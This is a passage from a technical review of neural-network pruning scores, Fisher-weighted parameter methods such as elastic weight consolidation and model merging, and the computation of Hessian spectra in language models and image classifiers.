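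Frantar and Alistarh pruned OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, in under 4.5 hours on one GPU. They could remove 50–60% of its weights with little loss of accuracy. Magnitude pruning preserved accuracy only up to about 10% of weights removed, and accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

With a fixed order, few weights remain to compensate for the error from pruning the last columns. Su and Wang (2026) found layers in which large weights cluster in a few blocks of columns. In those layers, their method, *ROSE*, starts with the blocks whose pruning would cause the most error. With 70% of the weights removed, this reduced the relative output error of one layer from 8.8% to 7.2%.

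A simpler method, called Wanda, removes weights without adjusting the others to compensate. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, score each weight by its size times the size of its input, |Wᵢⱼ|·‖Xⱼ‖, where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over the sample text. They derive this from SparseGPT's score by discarding the off-diagonal entries of XXᵀ before inverting it, which leaves Wᵢⱼ²‖Xⱼ‖², the square of the Wanda score. They describe the result as a revival of optimal brain damage, applied to each unit's output instead of the training loss. The squared score keeps the squared input from Le Cun and colleagues' second derivative but omits the other factor, ∂²L/∂aᵢ².

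Multiplying by the input matters in language models because a few of their activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. A small weight on such an input can contribute more to the output than a large weight elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also found that deleting the same share of weights from every row helps with language models but not with image classifiers.

| Method | Error it tries to limit | Curvature it keeps | Score for a weight w | Compensation |
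|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | None | None, as if all curvatures were equal | \|w\| | None |
| Optimal brain damage | Training loss | Diagonal | ½H_qq w² | Retraining |
| Optimal brain surgeon | Training loss | Full matrix | w²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq) | All other weights |
| Wanda | Layer's output error | Diagonal of XXᵀ | \|w\|·‖X_q‖ | None |
| SparseGPT | Layer's output error | Full XXᵀ | w²/[(XXᵀ)⁻¹]_qq | Weights further right in the same row |

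### How the scores compare now

At moderate compression, the full matrix adds little. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-65B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 67.0% to 66.7% with Wanda, 66.3% with SparseGPT and 62.7% with magnitude pruning. Accuracy fell further in the smaller LLaMA-7B, from 60.0% to 54.2% with Wanda, 54.9% with SparseGPT and 46.9% with magnitude pruning.

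The methods separate when more weights have to go. Su and Wang measured the perplexity of LLaMA3-8B, which is 6.14 before pruning.

| Weights removed | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 338,000 | 23.3 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| 70% | 1,620,000 | 123.8 | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| 80% | 8,540,000 | 987.0 | 203.5 | 172.1 |

At 80% sparsity, none of these models is very useful. SparseGPT took 4.8 minutes to prune a 7-billion-weight model and Wanda took 1.8 minutes, so the time saved is little reason to prefer Wanda at this size.

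Image generators show a similar pattern. Zhu and colleagues applied the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to diffusion models, which build a picture over many steps, and gave the early steps more weight in the curvature matrix because errors in those steps affect later ones. With half the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium removed, their method scored 0.65 on a measure meant to reflect human preference, compared with −0.11 for Wanda, −2.27 for magnitude pruning and 0.90 for the intact model. With 60% of the weights removed from the larger Flux.1-dev, their method scored 0.78 and Wanda scored 0.76.

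SparseGPT and its relatives score weights differently from Wanda and also compensate for deletions. Their advantage could come largely from the compensation, so these comparisons do not show that the surgeon's score is better at finding unimportant weights.

It is also unclear whether pruning should aim to preserve the layer's output. In *MOONSHOT*, Afriat, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran several pruning methods twice, once with the layer's output error and once with a quadratic approximation of the training loss. On Llama-3.2-1B with half its weights removed, using the training loss gave a lower perplexity with Wanda (30.5 against 35.7) but a higher one with SparseGPT (29.1 against 27.2). On DeiT-Tiny, an image classifier, with 60% of weights removed, it gave an accuracy of 62.3% against 54.2%. On ResNet-50, another image classifier, with 50% removed, it gave 50.9% against 76.6%, but with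 a standard error of 25 points, which suggests that one run failed completely. Combining the two losses reduced perplexity by up to 32.6%. Afriat and colleagues used the empirical Fisher in place of the Hessian of the training loss, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two losses.

*Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses the true Hessian instead of a Fisher substitute. Its score for weight i uses wᵢ(Hw)ᵢ, the weight times its row of the Hessian times the whole weight vector. The method computes these products layer by layer without writing out H, and includes the terms that link different layers. In the two-weight example, half of wᵢ(Hw)ᵢ is 1.81 for the first weight and 1.62 for the second. These add up to 3.43, the cost of deleting both, so the score includes the interactions that optimal brain damage leaves out. However, it includes them as if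 every weight in the network were being deleted. Most pruning keeps many weights, and interactions with those weights are not part of the cost.

To check the score, they switched off neurons one at a time in ResNet32, another image classifier, and measured the change in loss. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the score and the measured change was 0.44 on the CIFAR-100 image set, compared with 0.30 for optimal brain surgeon and 0.29 for optimal brain damage. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.42, barely above the 0.41 of a score that uses only the gradient. They also compared neurons across layers in several ways, and no scoring method's correlation exceeded 0.55 in any of these comparisons. Correlations at this level may be good enough for choosing what to prune, but the score is weak evidence about any particular neuron.

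In their pruning tests, the new score did best when few weights remained. With 90% of its weights removed, ResNet-20 kept 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 67.0% for magnitude pruning. Optimal brain damage fell to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, after the first tenth of the weights were removed. This seems to conflict with the original experiment, in which it predicted the effect of the first 30% of deletions well. The researchers report that vanishing gradients made some weights impossible to score, and that they fixed this in their own method by adding each weight's size to its score. If they ran optimal brain damage without that fix, its poor result is weak evidence about diagonal curvature in general.

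### What a low saliency shows

Optimal brain surgeon can give a low score to a weight that the trained network uses, because the score assumes that the other weights are adjusted to compensate for its removal. In the two-weight example, the second weight supplies nearly half of the output, and deleting it without compensation increases the loss by 0.81. Its score is only 0.154 because adjusting the first weight can replace most of its contribution.

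Zhang and Yang (2026), in *CORP*, measured how well the remaining parts of an image transformer can make up for deleted ones. They deleted whole hidden units and attention dimensions instead of single weights, fitted a linear formula that predicts the deleted activations from the remaining ones, and folded the prediction into the remaining weights. This compensation reduces a layer's error from the average squared size of everything the deleted units contributed to that of the part the remaining units cannot predict. Deleting 70% of these units and dimensions from the classifier DeiT-Huge reduced its accuracy from 85.0% to 43.8%, and compensation brought it back to 75.4%. The network had therefore been using the deleted parts, but much of what they contributed could be recovered from the rest.

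So anyone who wants to know what a trained network uses should look at the cost of deletion without compensation. Wanda's results are better evidence on this point than SparseGPT's, because Wanda leaves the surviving weights exactly as they were. LLaMA-65B really can do those seven tasks with half its weights set to zero. Even then, a weight with a low score may be sharing its job with others. (EigenDamage, a method from 2019, tries to reduce such interactions by pruning in a rotated basis, where the curvature should be closer to diagonal.)

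Compensation also complicates the use of pruning to make networks readable. Hassibi and Stork suggested that their pruned MONK's networks were simple enough for someone to recover the logical rules behind the data. But Optimal Brain Surgeon had changed every surviving weight, so the original network may not have used the rules that can be read off the pruned one.

Pruning can also change a model internally in ways that don't show up in its overall performance. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, tested whether *sparse autoencoders* trained on intact models still worked after the models were pruned. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use them to find features that correspond to recognizable concepts.

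They proved an upper bound on how much worse the autoencoder's reconstructions can get. The bound grows with the average squared change in the activations, Σᵢ λᵢ‖ΔW vᵢ‖², where ΔW is the change in the weights and vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the layer's input matrix, the average of xxᵀ over its inputs x. Changing the weights therefore does the most harm along directions in which the inputs are large. Magnitude pruning doesn't use the input matrix, Wanda uses only its diagonal, and SparseGPT uses all of it, so SparseGPT should preserve the autoencoder's reconstructions best.

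| Gemma-2-2b, half the weights removed | Intact | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance the autoencoder explains | 0.881 | 0.793 | 0.863 | 0.847 |
| Success at removing a spurious association by switching off features | 0.284 | 0.182 | 0.250 | 0.230 |
| How selectively switching off features affects the intended concept | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 0.033 |

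Magnitude pruning does the most damage, as expected. Wanda preserves the features better than SparseGPT on eight of nine measures for Gemma-2-2b and seven of nine for the larger Gemma-2-9b, although Gupte and colleagues describe the results as following the predicted order. SparseGPT still predicts text better on Gemma-2-2b, with a perplexity of 141 against Wanda's 212. Compensation might explain why SparseGPT preserves the features less well, since it protects a layer's total output but can change how the layer produces it. Gupte and colleagues did not test this explanation.

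The damage was worst in the middle layers, where magnitude pruning reduced success at removing spurious associations by 57%, even though those layers had the smallest errors of their own. Gupte and colleagues suspect that errors from earlier layers accumulate there, which a score computed one layer at a time cannot measure. When they pruned the early layers less and the later ones more, keeping the average at 50%, SparseGPT's perplexity fell from 141 to 98.

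## Weighting parameters by Fisher information

Pruning methods estimate the effect of setting a weight to zero. Other methods change weights without deleting them, for example to train a network on a second task or average two networks into one. Many of these methods measure each weight's importance by its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. If only weight i changes, by an amount δ, the KL divergence between the network's old and new predictions can be estimated as ½Fᵢδ², where Fᵢ is the weight's diagonal entry.

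### Elastic weight consolidation

A network that learns task A and then trains on task B usually loses its ability to do A, a problem known as *catastrophic forgetting*. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed slowing learning on the weights that matter most for A. They called the method *elastic weight consolidation* and derived it from Bayes' rule.

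They treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data for the two tasks are independent,

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B)

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last term does not depend on the weights. All the information about task A is therefore in the middle term, the *posterior*, the probability distribution over weights after seeing A's data.

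Computing the posterior exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the *Laplace approximation*. It expands the log of the posterior to second order around its peak, θ*, which they take to be the weights at the end of training on A. The slope at a peak is zero, so only a quadratic term remains, and a distribution with a quadratic logarithm is a Gaussian. They then replace the second derivatives with the Fisher matrix and keep only its diagonal. Training on task B now minimizes

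L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ ½λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffness λFᵢ. Taken literally, the derivation sets λ from the number of examples in task A, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose λ by search in their game experiments. The Bayesian argument therefore supports the penalty's form more than the value of λ.

Their first experiments used handwritten digits. Each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed order, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. A network with two hidden layers of 400 units forgot the first task when it trained on the second without a penalty. With an equally strong penalty on changes to every weight, it remembered more of the first task but could not learn the second properly. When the Fisher diagonal set the strength of the penalty on each weight, it did well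 on both. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the work in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and also found much less forgetting, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

The harder test was a single network learning ten Atari games in turn, drawn from a pool of 19. Kirkpatrick and colleagues capped each game's score at 1, which represented human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 because the network never learned to play more than one game at a time. With the penalty, the network learned several games, though its total was lower than ten separate networks would have achieved. The network also had some game-specific weights, so its performance did not depend on the penalty alone.

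To find out why their method fell short, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network trained on one game. Noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values lowered the score less than noise spread evenly, so the Fisher diagonal does contain information about importance. But noise restricted to weights that supposedly had no effect did as much damage as noise concentrated on weights with low Fisher values. They concluded that their method was overconfident about which weights were unimportant.

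The noise may have been too large for the quadratic approximation, or the sample of game screens may have left out situations in which those weights matter. Missing interactions between weights cannot explain this result if those Fisher values were truly zero, because the off-diagonal entry for weights i and j is at most √(FᵢFⱼ) in absolute value, which is zero when Fᵢ = 0.

### Averaging models

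Developers often fine-tune one pretrained model separately for several tasks and then want a single model that can do them all. The simplest way to merge the models is to average each weight. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, instead look for the weights that minimize the sum of the models' elastic penalties, with no new task to learn. For each weight j, this gives

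θⱼ = Σₘ λₘFₘⱼθₘⱼ / Σₘ λₘFₘⱼ

where m runs over the models and λₘ sets how much each model counts. A weight that matters more to one model ends up closer to that model's value. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the Fisher values and all the λₘ are equal.

Suppose two models with two weights each count equally.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: value (Fisher) | 1 (9) | 0 (1) |
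| Model B: value (Fisher) | 0 (1) | 1 (4) |
| Plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fisher merge | (9 × 1 + 1 × 0)/10 = 0.9 | (1 × 0 + 4 × 1)/5 = 0.8 |

The predicted increase in loss, ½F × (distance moved)² summed over both models and both weights, is 1.875 for the plain average and 0.85 for the Fisher merge.

This prediction ignores interactions between weights. If model A's full Fisher matrix is [[9, −3], [−3, 1]], the strongest negative interaction its diagonal allows, the estimated loss increase becomes 2.63 for plain averaging and 1.09 for diagonal Fisher merging. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the formula for merging with the full matrices, (ΣFₘ)⁻¹ΣFₘθₘ. Here it produces weights of about 1.17 and 0.90, with a loss increase of 0.78, so diagonal merging achieves more than four fifths of the possible improvement over plain averaging. Diagonal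 merging can also do worse than plain averaging. If A's matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] and B's is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, the loss increase is 0.25 with diagonal merging and 0.14 with plain averaging.

For each of three tasks, Matena and Raffel merged five fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT. Fisher merging beat plain averaging on all three. It did about as well as running all five models and averaging their predictions, which takes five times the computation. Other gains were small. On three tasks with scientific text, Fisher merging scored 83.1, 73.2 and 81.3, compared with 82.8, 72.5 and 81.7 for plain averaging, and most of these differences are within the variation between runs.

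When a weight's Fisher value is near zero in every model, the formula divides by a number close to zero. Matena and Raffel gave such weights a default value, copied from one chosen model, and found that the choice of default hardly affected performance. This is consistent with low-Fisher weights being unimportant, at least over the short distances between models fine-tuned from the same starting point.

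### Approximating a weight matrix

A third use is compression by *low-rank factorization*, which replaces an n × m weight matrix W with a product AB, where A is n × r and B is r × m. If r is small enough, A and B together have fewer entries than W. The standard tool is the *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which splits W into rank-one pieces ordered by size. Keeping the r largest pieces gives the smallest total squared error in the weights, but this method treats every weight as equally important.

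Hsu, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization*, tested whether the small pieces really matter least. They sorted the pieces in each layer of a BERT model into ten groups by size and removed one group at a time from all layers. Removing the smallest group hurt performance as much as removing the second largest. They therefore weighted each error by the empirical Fisher:

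Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(Wᵢⱼ − (AB)ᵢⱼ)²

Half of this sum is the diagonal estimate of the damage from replacing W with AB. The sum generally has no closed-form minimizer, so Hsu and colleagues gave all the weights that multiply the same input one shared score, the sum of their Fisher values. One can then multiply each group of weights by the square root of its score, apply an ordinary SVD, and undo the scaling.

BERT's average score on eight language tasks was 85.4 before compression. When Hsu and colleagues kept a third of the ranks, the score fell to 39.0 with ordinary SVD and 58.2 with Fisher weighting. Further training raised these scores to 81.6 and 83.6, reducing the advantage of Fisher weighting from 19.2 points to 2.0.

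### Moving a weight and deleting it

The elastic penalty multiplies Fᵢ by the squared distance the weight moves. Deleting a weight moves it by |wᵢ|, so the estimated increase in loss is ½Fᵢwᵢ². This is the optimal brain damage score with the Fisher diagonal in place of the Hessian diagonal. Because this score also depends on the weight's size, it can rank the same weights in the opposite order from Fᵢ alone.

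| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher value F | 100 | 1 |
| Value w | 0.01 | 1 |
| Cost of moving it by 0.1, ½F(0.1)² | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Cost of deleting it, ½Fw² | 0.005 | 0.5 |

Weight 1 is already almost zero, so deleting it hardly changes its value. Someone pruning this network should therefore delete it first, even though someone teaching the network a new task should hold it in place.

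In their tests of Adam's squared-gradient record, Li and colleagues pruned weights by ½Fᵢwᵢ², but used Fᵢ alone to choose which half of a model's fine-tuned weights to keep, resetting the rest to their pretrained values. The quadratic approximation suggests a different score for that choice, ½Fᵢ times the squared distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained values, because resetting a weight that fine-tuning barely changed does little harm.

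Raw Fisher values also depend on the scaling of a network's weights. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the diagonal entries are b² for a and a² for b. Both equal 1 at a = b = 1. At a = 2 and b = ½ the network computes the same function, but the entries are ¼ and 4, which makes b look 16 times as important as a. Multiplying each entry by the squared weight gives 1 in all four cases. Fᵢwᵢ² is therefore the better measure of which weights a computation relies on, though it only estimates the effect of deleting one weight at a time.

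### What success in these uses proves

In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the full Fisher matrix predicts a loss increase of 2t² when both weights are raised by t, and no increase when one is raised by t and the other lowered by t. The diagonal predicts an increase of t² in both cases, so it does not distinguish the direction the network uses from the one it doesn't.

An elastic penalty built from this diagonal still works. It resists the harmless move unnecessarily, but doubling λ makes it resist the harmful one enough. In general, with n weights, the full quadratic form is at most n times the diagonal estimate, so a large enough λ limits the damage however the weights interact. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (de Haan, Taoudi-Benchekroun et al., 2026) derives a bound on forgetting under elastic weight consolidation that also grows with the number of weights. A large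 λ leaves less freedom to learn the new task. Large networks can often learn it anyway because, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued, they probably have a good solution for the new task near the old solution.

So the penalty only has to guard against damage, and it should take little computation. It needs some information about which parameters matter, since penalizing changes to all of them equally failed, but a very rough estimate is enough. In van de Ven's tests, a penalty based on even the crudest version of the Fisher diagonal did far better than no penalty.

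These successes also come mostly from an easy setting, in which the network is told which task it faces. When it must choose among old and new classes together, training on each new example lowers the outputs for the old classes. De Haan and colleagues argue that no penalty on the weights can cancel this effect, even with a perfect estimate of the curvature, because the effect varies with the example and the penalty does not.

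### Tests against richer approximations

The diagonal approximation remains popular because it takes little computation and memory. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) uses it for that reason and leaves richer approximations to future work. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) instead proposes a rank-one matrix for image generators, which includes interactions between weights but has curvature along only one direction.

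Errors in the diagonal approximation matter more in compression. *Scalable Kronecker-Factored Fisher Approximation for Neural Network Parameter Sensitivity* (Chekalina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2025) compared Hsu and colleagues' method with one that approximates each layer's Fisher matrix by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, which keeps many of the interactions between weights in a layer. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B by 20% raised its perplexity from 7.2 to 354 with Hsu and colleagues' method and to 22.6 with the Kronecker method. Some of this gap may come from Hsu and colleagues' shared scores, which are coarser than a full diagonal. In small networks trained on artificial data, the diagonal did adequately when the inputs were uncorrelated but fell behind as correlations grew, as one would expect if ignoring interactions causes the gap.

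Gradients may also matter less here than interactions. On Llama 2 7B, again at 20%, Hsu and colleagues' method gave a perplexity of 66.2. SVD-LLM, which weights the error using only the layer's activations, gave 12.1, close to the Kronecker method's 11.1.

*Task arithmetic* subtracts a pretrained model's weights from a fine-tuned model's to get a *task vector*, then adds several task vectors to the pretrained weights. The vectors tend to interfere with one another. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues, 2026) reduces this interference with a penalty during fine-tuning. The method replaces the network with its linear approximation around the pretrained weights, so adding a task vector τ changes the outputs by exactly Jτ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the weights. The average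 squared change on another task's inputs is then τᵀGτ, where G is the average of JᵀJ on those inputs. After G is computed, training no longer needs the other task's data.

The full G is too large to store, so Porrello and colleagues use K-FAC. They sum K-FAC's two matrices for each layer across tasks, so memory does not grow with the number of tasks. Because the network is linear in its weights, the quadratic formula for the change in outputs has no higher-order error, so any difference between using the diagonal and using K-FAC comes from how well each approximates G.

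They combined task vectors for eight image-classification datasets in three sizes of the vision model CLIP, without tuning how strongly to add each vector.

| Average accuracy | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 76.7% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Diagonal | 80.1% | 82.9% | 87.9% |
| K-FAC | 85.8% | 88.3% | 91.6% |
| Penalty computed from the other tasks' data | 85.0% | 88.2% | 90.9% |
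| Separate model for each task | 90.9% | 92.4% | 93.8% |

In the smallest model, the diagonal approximation gives a little over a third of K-FAC's improvement, and in the largest it gives none. It is too rough here, probably because eight separately trained changes must all fit into the same weights.

K-FAC, the better approximation, still takes fairly little time and memory. Estimating its matrices for all eight tasks took four minutes, with 128 examples per task. For ViT-B/16 the matrices occupy about 550 MB. Keeping only blocks of them reduced this to 70 MB but lowered accuracy to 87.1%. K-FAC also loses some of the benefit of the penalty it approximates. On six language tasks with the model T5-base, it raised accuracy from 76.9% to 78.7%, while the penalty computed directly from the other tasks' data reached 81.3%.

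## Computing and reading a Hessian spectrum

The full Hessian is too large to write out, so people use approximations such as the diagonal and K-FAC. But one can still multiply the full Hessian by a vector without writing it out, and use enough of these products to find the directions of highest curvature and the rough shape of the *spectrum*, the whole set of eigenvalues.

### Multiplying by the Hessian

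To compute Hv, one computes the gradient g, then the number gᵀv, and then the gradient of that number with v held fixed. The derivative of gᵀv with respect to weight i is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ, which is entry i of Hv. In the two-weight network with v = (1, 1), gᵀv is (a + b)(ab − 1). Both of its derivatives equal 2 at a = b = 1, so Hv = (2, 2), as before. The blog post *Recipe* gives PyTorch code for the three steps. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (Podorozhny, 2026) reports that each product takes about as long as computing two gradients.

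The alternative is to compute the gradient at two nearby points and take the difference:

Hv ≈ [g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv)] / 2ε

The finite-difference method also takes two gradients. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses it for models spread over many processors, because each processor can shift its own share of the weights. The size of the shift, ε, is hard to choose. If it is too large, higher-order terms distort the answer. If it is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal and rounding errors obscure their difference. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the largest eigenvalues stood out clearly for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

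Automatic differentiation can also miss curvature in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, gives the example of a unit that computes max(0, x − w), where x follows a standard normal distribution. For any single x, the slope with respect to w is either −1 or 0, so the computed second derivative is zero. But as w rises, fewer inputs exceed it, so the average slope changes. The true second derivative of the average output is about 0.4 at w = 0, while the computed value stays at zero however much data is used. The Gauss-Newton matrix avoids this error because it uses only first derivatives of the network.

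Hessian-vector products (Hv) include interactions between layers, so they can be used to test methods that treat each layer separately. Granziol and Juarev ran this test on the 28 layers of Qwen-0.6B with a random v. When they ignored the other layers, each layer's part of Hv had a relative error of 94%. This is a serious warning about treating layers separately, but the error is so large partly because v moved all 28 layers at once, which added up many weak interactions.

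### Finding the top eigenvectors

*Power iteration* repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue gradually dominates. *Deflation* finds the next eigenvector by repeating the process while removing the components along those already found.

```
found = empty list
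repeat k times:
    v = random vector of length 1
    repeat until v settles, apart from its sign:
        z = H v                        (one Hessian-vector product)
        λ = vᵀz
        subtract from z its part along each vector in found
        v = z / length of z
    add (λ, v) to found
```

Power iteration needs memory for only a few vectors, but it can be slow when the top two eigenvalues are close. If they are 10 and 1, and the starting vector has equal components along both eigenvectors, two steps shrink the second component to 1% of the first. If they are 10 and 9, this takes 44 steps. Power iteration also converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) uses the Lanczos algorithm instead for this reason.

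### Estimating the whole spectrum

Unlike power iteration, which keeps only the latest vector, the *Lanczos algorithm* uses all of them. It turns the successive products into orthogonal vectors q₁, …, q_m and summarizes how H acts on them in an m × m matrix T. The eigenvalues of T, called *Ritz values*, approximate eigenvalues of H, and the largest and smallest become accurate first.

```
q[1] = random vector of length 1
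for j = 1 to m:
    z = H q[j]                         (one Hessian-vector product)
    α[j] = q[j]ᵀz
    for i = 1 to j:
        z = z − (q[i]ᵀz) q[i]          (keep the vectors at right angles)
    β[j] = length of z;  stop if it is zero
    q[j+1] = z / β[j]
T = table with the α's on the diagonal and the β's on either side of it
Ritz values = eigenvalues of T
weight of each = squared first entry of its unit eigenvector in T
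```

*Stochastic Lanczos quadrature* uses each Ritz value's weight to estimate the fraction of eigenvalues near it. A random starting vector of length one has, on average, a squared overlap of 1/P with each of the P eigenvectors. A Ritz value with weight 0.3 therefore represents about 30% of the eigenvalues.

In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, the starting vector (1, 0) gives Ritz values of 2 and 0 with weights of ½ each, which matches the true spectrum exactly. The starting vector (1, 1)/√2 gives only the value 2, with weight 1, because it is an eigenvector. *WinQ* (2026) averages over several random starting vectors to reduce this kind of error. In a large network, one can be enough, because each Ritz value in the interior of the spectrum averages over very many eigenvalues.

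*A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed spectra of a language model, computed with 1,200 Lanczos steps on a model with 168 million weights. As a rule of thumb, m steps can resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest.

| Lanczos steps | Smallest eigenvalue resolved, relative to the largest | Cost in gradients | Memory for the vectors, 168 million weights |
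|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/100 | about 20 | about 6 GB |
| 100 | 1/10,000 | about 200 | about 63 GB |
| 1,200 | 1/1,440,000 | about 2,400 | about 750 GB |

Meterez and colleagues computed every Hessian-vector product over 10 million tokens. If each product takes as much computation as two gradients, one spectrum takes roughly eight times as much computation as training the model on its 3 billion tokens.

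The memory is needed to store every earlier vector. In exact arithmetic, it would be enough to subtract from each new vector the parts along the last two. In practice, rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the algorithm then finds the same eigenvalue again and returns "ghost" copies of it. When Meterez and colleagues tried using only the last two vectors, accuracy broke down at around 100 steps regardless of numerical precision, so they kept every vector. Storing the vectors in 16-bit precision also reduced accuracy, while 64-bit was no better than 32-bit. Granziol and Juarev found a different 16-bit format (bfloat16) good enough on Pythia-160M, but they looked mainly at the largest eigenvalues, which are the easiest to compute accurately.

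Eigenvalue estimates depend less on the data sample than eigenvector estimates do. *Learning Rate Matters* found about 500 training examples enough for a stable estimate of the top eigenvalue, and Meterez and colleagues saw no significant change in the spectrum when they used 100 million tokens instead of 10 million. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) measured the space spanned by the top nine eigenvectors of an image classifier, and found that the spaces computed from 128 and 256 images were on average 24° and 14° away from the one computed from 512. Anyone who wants to interpret or remove directions should therefore check that those directions remain stable when the sample changes.

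### The bulk, the outliers and the classes

In nearly all trained classifiers, most Hessian eigenvalues lie close to zero, forming the *bulk*, and a few *outliers* are far larger. In the classifier from *Hessian Surgery*, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the largest eigenvalue is about 62,000 times as large as those in the bulk. As Arjevani recounts, Levent Sagun and colleagues described this pattern in 2016 and 2018 and noticed that the number of outliers roughly matched the number of classes.

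Vardan Papyan explained why the number of outliers roughly matches the number of classes in a series of papers between 2018 and 2020. In the Fisher form of the Gauss-Newton matrix, each example contributes one gradient for every possible answer. Papyan grouped these gradients by the example's true class and by the possible answer, which gives C² groups for C classes. The spread within the groups produces the bulk, and the group averages produce the larger eigenvalues. For a given true class, the averages for the wrong answers are similar, since they all move probability away from the right answer. So each class has one strong shared direction, and there are about C outliers. The count is often C − 1, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. *Hessian Surgery* finds nine outliers for its ten classes, and Kühn and Rosenow find nine in their CIFAR-10 network.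 Finding out what these directions do in the network takes separate experiments.

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. When they used small or medium batches, its spectrum had a distinct head of about 8,192 eigenvalues. The eigenvectors for these eigenvalues lay mostly in the unembedding matrix, the last layer, which turns activations into logits. With large batches the head was no longer distinct, which they attribute to how Adam rescales the weights.

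After the head, the eigenvalues decline smoothly. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, the i-th largest is roughly proportional to 1/i^0.96, and the eigenvectors are spread over the layers in proportion to the number of weights in each. Eigenvalues described as "near zero" can therefore differ greatly in size. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) estimates that about 98% of the eigenvalues are too small to resolve even with 1,200 steps.

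The full Hessian also has negative eigenvalues. Podorozhny counts only those larger in magnitude than a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, to exclude numerical noise around zero. Meterez and colleagues found that, in the Hessian rescaled by Adam, the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones for medium batches and much larger for large batches. Their eigenvectors lay almost entirely in the matrices that feed the hidden neurons. The suspected cause is neurons that hardly ever switch on. Adam's running average of squared gradients for their weights falls almost to zero, and dividing by it inflates the curvature. If so, these huge values are due more to Adam's rescaling than to the network itself.

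### A spectrum for a 120-billion-parameter model

In February 2026, Granziol and Juarev published an estimate of the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model, the first for a language model of that size. They used Wikipedia text in sequences of 64 tokens and took ten Lanczos steps. At four bytes per number, a single vector for this model takes up 480 GB, so they kept only the vectors needed for the next step and did not reorthogonalize. The estimate includes very large negative eigenvalues.

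Ten Lanczos steps are enough to support that finding. Each Ritz value is the curvature along some direction, so if the Hessian-vector products are accurate, a negative Ritz value means that the loss curves downward at least that steeply in at least one direction. Ghost copies are also unlikely after so few steps. The main doubt is whether the products are accurate. Granziol and Juarev used a finite-difference step of ε = 10⁻⁴, which worked on Pythia, but their formula gives a step of about 0.1 for bfloat16 gradients.

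Ten steps reveal very little else, because they give only ten Ritz values to represent 120 billion eigenvalues. By the rule of thumb, the smallest eigenvalue they can resolve is 1/100 of the largest. Meterez and colleagues found that large eigenvalues of both signs effectively halve the number of steps, which would raise that limit to 1/25. Ten steps can recover nine well-separated outliers in an image classifier, but they cannot count the thousands that a large vocabulary may produce or distinguish a small eigenvalue from zero. With sequences of 64 tokens, the estimate also leaves out any computation that needs a longer context.

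Granziol and Juarev interpret the negative eigenvalues as a sign that the model has not memorized this text, and suggest a link to hallucination. A simpler explanation is that the model is not at a minimum of this loss, which OpenAI may never have trained it to minimize.

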